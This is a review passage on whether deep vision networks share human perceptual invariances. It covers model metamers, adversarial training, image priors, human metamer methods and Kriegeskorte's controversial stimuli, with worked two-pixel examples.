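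*A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) explains mathematically why a model that predicts brain activity well can be poor at controlling it. Suppose again that two pixels are always equally bright in photographs and that a brain cell fires in proportion to the left one. This time the network keeps both values, and researchers fit a weight to each. Weights of 1 (left) and 0 (right) predict the cell's firing perfectly, but so do weights of 0 and 1, because the right pixel always equals the left.

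Now the researchers start from (5, 5) and try to raise the cell's firing from 5 to 6. Using the model with the correct weights, they brighten the left pixel, giving (6, 5), and the cell fires at 6. Using the other model, they brighten the right pixel, giving (5, 6), and the cell stays at 5.

Fine detail accounts for little of the variation between real photographs, so fitting a model on them does not precisely determine its weights for fine detail. A model with large errors in those weights will generate fine-grained patterns that have little effect on the neuron. It may still correctly predict which of a better model's images will affect the neuron, as some models did in the experiments, because those images are closer to natural ones.

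The position paper on the NeuroAI Turing Test says that a model that reliably predicts a system can also be used to control it. The monkey experiments suggest that accurately predicting neurons' responses to photographs is not enough to make a model reliable in this sense. They also add to the evidence for adversarial training, which helped in two otherwise very different experiments, one with people naming objects and one on single neurons in monkeys.

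### Will larger networks converge on the brain?

These gaps may not close by themselves as networks improve. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that networks trained on large and varied data tend to converge on the same representations, and speculated that the brain's visual representations are another instance of this. In *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, Mineault (2026) explains that neuroscientists could simply wait for better AI if this were exactly right, but argues that it is not.

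This hypothesis allows networks trained on limited data to have flaws of their own, so idiosyncratic invariances in a network trained on a million photographs do not contradict it. The five networks with larger training sets are harder to reconcile with it, because people could not recognize their late-stage metamers either. On the other hand, if other networks recognize a network's metamers, people tend to recognize them too. In their 2025 paper, Feather and colleagues mention this alongside other signs of convergence. But they stress that the best way to represent the world depends on a system's constraints, which are very different for brains and machines, and they leave open whether a large network without the brain's constraints would represent the world as the brain does.

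Recent comparisons of networks with the brain count against convergence. Linsley and colleagues found that networks predicted IT better as their accuracy on ImageNet rose to about 70%, at which point they explained roughly half of the variation in firing. Above that accuracy, their predictions got worse. EVA-02, a 2023 network that outperformed people at labeling ImageNet photographs, predicted IT no better than a small network from 2019. Linsley and colleagues also asked people to mark the parts of a photograph that matter for recognizing the object. The most accurate networks relied on parts increasingly different from the ones people marked.

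Mineault adds that networks still explain only about half of the variation in IT, much as they did ten years ago. He also cites a 2026 study by Muzellec and Kar, who reversed the usual test and tried to predict networks' units from neurons. This was harder than predicting neurons from units, which suggests that networks represent many features that the brain does not. Other researchers have found that networks and brains share a small set of dimensions. Mineault thinks both findings can be true, because the shared dimensions account for most of the variation between images and the rest barely affects standard comparisons.

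A network can explain half of the variation and still reach 90% of the agreement between animals, because the two figures have different baselines. If one monkey's neurons explained 56% of the variation in another's, a network that explained 50% would be at about 90% of that level. Much of the missing half could then be differences between individual monkeys, which no general model could predict. The decline that Linsley and colleagues found is harder to explain this way, because individual differences would limit how well any network could do but would not make the more accurate networks do worse.

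## Objections to the metamer test and the replies

Little published criticism seems to target the metamer test directly. Later researchers, such as Lukas and colleagues and Xu and colleagues, mostly adopt the test and extend it to new cases. Feather and colleagues raise most of the objections themselves at the end of their 2023 paper. In *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (2021), Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues come closest to an outside critique. They argue, partly in response to Feather's 2019 results, that conclusions about a network depend heavily on how researchers generate the images.

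### Images that nobody meets in nature

Networks have so many parameters that one could agree with people about photographs and still do almost anything with other images. A critic can therefore say that failures on images resembling static are expected and reveal little about how the network handles an ordinary picture of a bear. Feather and colleagues accept that the divergence is unsurprising when seen this way.

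Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) found in *Don't trust your eyes* that synthetic images optimized to excite a chosen unit take largely different paths through an ordinary network than natural images do. A late-stage metamer also usually produces different activations from its reference before the matched stage. But from that stage onward, the network treats the two almost identically. The test is meant to detect this similarity, so the different path through earlier stages is not a good reason to dismiss the result.

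Feather and colleagues reply that a network with this many parameters need not have unrecognizable metamers. Adversarial training and better downsampling made metamers easier to recognize, although the search still started from noise and nothing in it favored natural-looking images. Such modest changes should not have helped if unrecognizable metamers were inevitable.

This answers the claim that the wrong invariances are inevitable, but it does not show that they affect how a network handles photographs. Someone who only wants to predict responses to photographs could reasonably ignore them. A theory of human vision has to cover more than photographs, because people also see static and recognize it as static.

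The wrong invariances also matter for applications. Feather and colleagues expect them to hinder signal enhancement, in which a computer adjusts a sound until a model of hearing responds as desired. The adjusted sound can easily produce the desired response in the model but not in the listener. Similarly, in the monkey experiments, images made with ordinary networks often failed to control the neurons.

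### How much depends on the way the images are made

Researchers who visualize what a network has learned often add a prior, an assumption about what natural images look like. In practice, this is a penalty that the computer minimizes along with the mismatch in activations. A smoothness penalty, for example, adds up the squared differences between neighboring pixels, so it is larger for speckled images than for smooth ones.

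The two-pixel network that adds brightness values shows how a prior can hide an invariance. Suppose again that both pixels are always equal in photographs. Let the reference be (5, 5) and the starting noise (6, 3). Without a prior, the search ends at (6.5, 3.5), which has the right sum but looks unlike any photograph. With a smoothness penalty, it ends at (5, 5), the smoothest image with a sum of 10. People would now recognize the metamer perfectly, even though the network's output still doesn't depend on the difference between the pixels.

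Feather and colleagues left priors out because they wanted to know whether a network by itself has human-like invariances, and a prior supplies some of the likeness from outside. They still measured how much difference a prior would make. Using a standard AlexNet, they added a smoothness penalty and a penalty on extreme pixel values, both taken from a well-known earlier paper on visualization. They also tried a version that made the first steps of the search 16 times larger than usual, to give the penalties the best chance of helping.

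The 20 participants recognized the smoothed metamers significantly better than the ordinary ones, but still less well than metamers from an adversarially trained network made without any prior, and far less well than natural images. The smoothing penalties also made it harder to match metamers to their references. At AlexNet's first stage, only 2 of 400 metamers met the acceptance criteria under the strongest smoothing, so the researchers had to use weaker smoothing at early stages. The accepted metamers still tended to match their references less closely than ordinary ones did.

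The experiment covers one network and one fairly simple kind of prior. A modern image generator would be a much stronger prior and could probably make metamers look natural for almost any network. But this would make the test worse, because people would mostly be recognizing what the generator added.

Nanda and colleagues compared three ways of generating the images. The first had no prior, as in Feather's work. The second added a "human-leaning" prior that included smoothing. The third added an adversarial term, which pushed each image to look as different as possible from the original while still matching its activations. They then used LPIPS, an automatic measure of how different two images look to people, to estimate how many of the images looked closer to the original than to the noise the search started from.

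| Network, trained on ImageNet | No prior | Human-leaning prior | Adversarial term |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, ordinary | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| ResNet18, adversarially trained | 42% | 47% | 0.3% |
| ResNet50, ordinary | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| ResNet50, adversarially trained | 51% | 46% | 14% |

The scores depend on how the images are generated. An ordinary ResNet50 shares nothing with human vision by one method and a little by another, and an adversarially trained ResNet18 drops from 42% to almost nothing. On a dataset of smaller images, using the prior raised one adversarially trained network's score from 0.25% to 41%. Nanda and colleagues conclude that human-leaning priors make networks seem more like people than they are. They recommend generating images without a prior when comparing networks, which supports Feather's choice to do so.

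The scores are rough. People judged only the images made without a prior, and they matched far more of the adversarially trained ResNet50's images to the original than LPIPS did: 99.5%, compared with about 5% for the ordinary version. The low scores in the last column are also partly a result of the method, since LPIPS was used both to steer those images and to score them. Still, Nanda and colleagues show examples from an adversarially trained network that look nothing like the original.

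These examples matter because Feather's argument, strictly speaking, requires people to recognize all of a network's metamers. A search that starts from noise and pushes the image neither toward nor away from the original finds only a sample of them. The best networks in her experiments may therefore have many unrecognizable metamers that the search missed.

### Imperfect matches and uneven samples

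One objection is that the small error left after matching may contain what people need to recognize the bear. This is unlikely, because closer matches were no easier to recognize. Feather and colleagues also tried other optimization strategies, which changed how the metamers looked, but people still recognized them poorly. They acknowledge that relying on optimization could be a limitation for some other models.

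Uneven sampling is harder to rule out. A network may have an enormous number of metamers for one photograph, and the search may not sample them evenly. This cannot explain away the basic finding, because an unrecognizable metamer is a failure however rare it is. But it could distort comparisons between networks. If half of the metamers of each of two networks were unrecognizable, but the search found those more often in one network, that network would wrongly look worse. Feather and colleagues know of no reason to think this happens, but they admit that it is not obvious how to exclude it. Nanda and colleagues found that the starting image made little difference to their results, which is somewhat reassuring.

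A recognizable metamer does not show that a network perceives as people do, either. In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) changed a photograph of a goose step by step toward a photograph of a Scottish terrier. At each step they removed the part of the change that would have altered the network's confidence in the label "goose". The final image looked like a terrier, but a standard ResNet50 still labeled it a goose with high confidence. They repeated this with about 1,000 photographs and five targets for each. All the mixtures of a starting photograph and its final image also kept the starting photograph's label, with an average confidence of 0.96.

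The method also worked on an adversarially trained ResNet50. By one measure, that network was even less sensitive to the changes than the ordinary one, with an average confidence of 0.83, compared with 0.56, across blends of a photograph and two such final images. This complicates the favorable findings about adversarial training, but it does not contradict Feather's results. Balasubramanian and colleagues held only the confidence in one label constant, whereas a metamer has to match every activation at a stage. Their images therefore show that a network labels far too many images "goose", but not that it represents a goose and a terrier identically at any earlier stage.

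### Whether people have private invariances too

Much of the gap between networks and people consists of invariances specific to each network, and each person may have some too. If researchers could generate metamers from one person's brain, those metamers might look like static to everyone else. Failing the metamer test would then be common to recognition systems in general, rather than a difference between people and machines.

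Feather and colleagues raise this possibility and concede that they cannot test it directly, because nobody has the necessary access to a brain. They reply that several changes to training and design substantially reduced networks' idiosyncratic invariances, so a recognition system need not have so many. This shows only that people could lack idiosyncratic invariances. Evolution and development might have removed them, or might have left each person with a different set.

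How much this objection matters depends on the claim. If a participant sees static in an image that a network classifies as a bear, the network is wrong as a model of that participant's recognition, whatever other people's brains are like. The objection is stronger against using human recognizability as a standard for networks in general. If people could not recognize each other's metamers, then by the logic of the NeuroAI Turing Test it would be unfair to require that they recognize a network's.

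A method for finding human metamers has made some progress on this. *MAME*, which first appeared in March 2025 and came out in the *Journal of Vision* in August 2026, criticizes the usual approach as indirect because it reveals human metamers only if researchers already have a network that resembles human vision. The new method instead alters a photograph until a person can just notice the change.

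On each trial, a participant looked at a fixed point while a photograph and an altered version appeared one after the other off to the side. One of the two then appeared again, and the participant said which it was. The computer made the alteration smaller after two correct answers in a row and larger after a mistake. This procedure finds the size of change that the participant detects about 71% of the time. A photograph with a smaller change is roughly a metamer of the original for that person. Eight people took part, and the researchers tested 18 kinds of change at three distances from the fixed point.

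The participants' limits were fairly similar, with a standard deviation across people of about 10% to 20% of the average, depending on the condition. But these figures average over the different kinds of change, which could hide individual differences in any one kind. The method also tests only images close to a photograph, whereas a network's strangest metamers are far from it. The search also depends partly on a network, because an adversarially trained ResNet50 supplied the directions of change. The study begins to make the missing comparison, but it does not establish whether people have metamers that others would see as static.

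One of its findings seems to contradict Feather's. People were least sensitive to changes defined by the network's earliest stage, and the researchers infer that this stage matches human vision less well than later ones do. Feather's experiments found problems in the late stages instead. However, the two methods detect opposite faults, and a network could easily have one early on and the other later. *MAME* tests for changes that the network registers but people miss, while model metamers reveal changes that people notice but the network does not register. The tasks also differ, because people can detect a difference between two pictures without recognizing what is in them.

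### Matching several networks at once

If idiosyncratic invariances are the main reason metamers are hard to recognize, an image that matches several networks at once should be easier to recognize, because each network's peculiarities would matter less. Lukas and colleagues tested this in 2025 by switching between networks every ten steps of the search, for 40,000 steps in total. One of their sets contained four convolutional networks, including AlexNet and ResNet50.

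Metamers from the late stages of this set became recognizable. Networks not used to make the metamers labeled about 42% of the late-stage ones correctly, compared with less than 20% in most earlier experiments. A set of adversarially trained convolutional networks also did well, but transformers did not. Standard transformers produced metamers that looked unnatural and were hard to recognize, while adversarially trained ones produced natural-looking images that other networks often mislabeled.

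Lukas and colleagues had no human participants in their study, so they relied on their own viewing when they called a metamer recognizable to people. Their late stage also came before the networks' final stages, where Feather found the worst failures.

The improvement might also arise simply because each added network is a further constraint, which forces the result closer to the original even if none of the networks has a human-like invariance. Suppose one network keeps only the sum of two pixels and another keeps only the left pixel. The image (2, 8) has many metamers for either network, but only (2, 8) itself matches both. Lukas and colleagues note that the metamers from their adversarially trained sets looked like precise reconstructions of the reference, as one would expect if too little was free to vary. The study fits the idea that private invariances cause the failure, but it is weak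 evidence that the invariances left over are human ones.

### Recognition without discarding anything

The test looks for invariances that people and networks share, but the brain may recognize objects without discarding information. Feather and colleagues suggest that it might "untangle" the information, keeping an object's identity and its pose, or a word and the speaker's voice, in separate directions of the same representation. A later process could then read out the identity and ignore the rest.

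Suppose a system turns each two-pixel image into two numbers, the sum and the difference (right minus left). It represents (2, 8) as 10 and 6, and (5, 5) as 10 and 0. A readout that uses only the sum gives both images the same label. The labeling is invariant to moving brightness between the pixels, but the representation is not, since it keeps enough information to reconstruct either image exactly.

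If the brain works like this, a failed test still counts against a network. People cannot name the object in the metamer, so the network has lost something that identifies it, and rearranging the remaining information cannot restore it. Even in an untangled system, the final readout has to ignore the same differences that people do, so failures at the last stage count against the network even if the hypothesis is true.

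Researchers would, however, change the remedy and try to make networks keep more information in a convenient arrangement, rather than discard the right information. A pass would also be weaker evidence that a network matches the brain. An untangled network would pass because its metamers barely differ from the originals, and a network that copies its input passes for the same reason. A network that discarded only pose could also pass while differing from a brain that keeps pose. Researchers would therefore have to check separately whether they can read out identity and pose as easily from the network as from the brain.

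Feather and colleagues think that training on several tasks might promote untangling. The one relevant experiment so far is not very encouraging, since people could not recognize metamers from the deepest layers of the 2019 audio network trained on both words and background sounds. But a listener performs far more than two tasks.

They have more hope for generative models. Most recognition networks are discriminative, meaning they estimate which label is probable given an image. A generative model estimates how probable an image is given a label, so it has to represent what bears look like in general and cannot rely only on what separates them from dogs. It would assign static a very low probability given the label "bear".

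### Stimuli that make models disagree

Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, a neuroscientist at Columbia University, and his colleagues have developed a rival way to test models with synthetic images. They look for stimuli about which two networks make different predictions, rather than asking what one network ignores. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) used this method in *Controversial stimuli* to compare networks as models of human cognition. A review in *Nature Reviews Neuroscience*, which the Kriegeskorte Lab announced in August (*New Publication*, 2026), brings together later work.

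In the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models*, Kriegeskorte uses handwritten digits to explain the method. People and networks all classify ordinary digits almost perfectly, so the results cannot distinguish the networks. The researchers therefore made images that two networks confidently classified as different digits, such as a 3 and a 7. They did this for every pair of networks and every pair of digits, then asked people what they saw. At least one of the two networks must be wrong about each image, and both can be. Kriegeskorte says that people sometimes see nothing in particular, and that "we usually find that all our current models are wrong."

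The two approaches overlap. When one network labels its own metamer a bear and another labels it a clock, the metamer is already a stimulus on which they disagree. But each approach can reveal faults that the other misses. If every network in a comparison ignores the same thing that people notice, the networks will not disagree over it, but the metamers of any one of them could reveal the fault. Metamers cannot show that a network lacks an invariance that people have, whereas a controversial image can, because one network may change its answer where people and the other network do not.

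Kriegeskorte's method is better suited to choosing between models that are all imperfect, since each image favors one prediction over another. It can also partly avoid the objection that the stimuli are unnatural. Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026) compared six networks with the same design but different training tasks, using both pairs of faces chosen to make the networks disagree and pairs chosen at random. They had 864 people judge how different the faces looked. Faces are much closer to everyday experience than static is, so a network's failure on them would be harder to dismiss.

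In the digit experiments, purely discriminative networks could not explain what people saw in the ambiguous images, and Kriegeskorte concludes that human vision combines fast discriminative processing with generative processing. This fits Feather's expectation that generative models would have more recognizable metamers. But handwritten digits are far easier to recognize than objects in photographs. Feather and colleagues wrote in 2023 that researchers did not yet know how to build generative models that recognize objects as well as people do.
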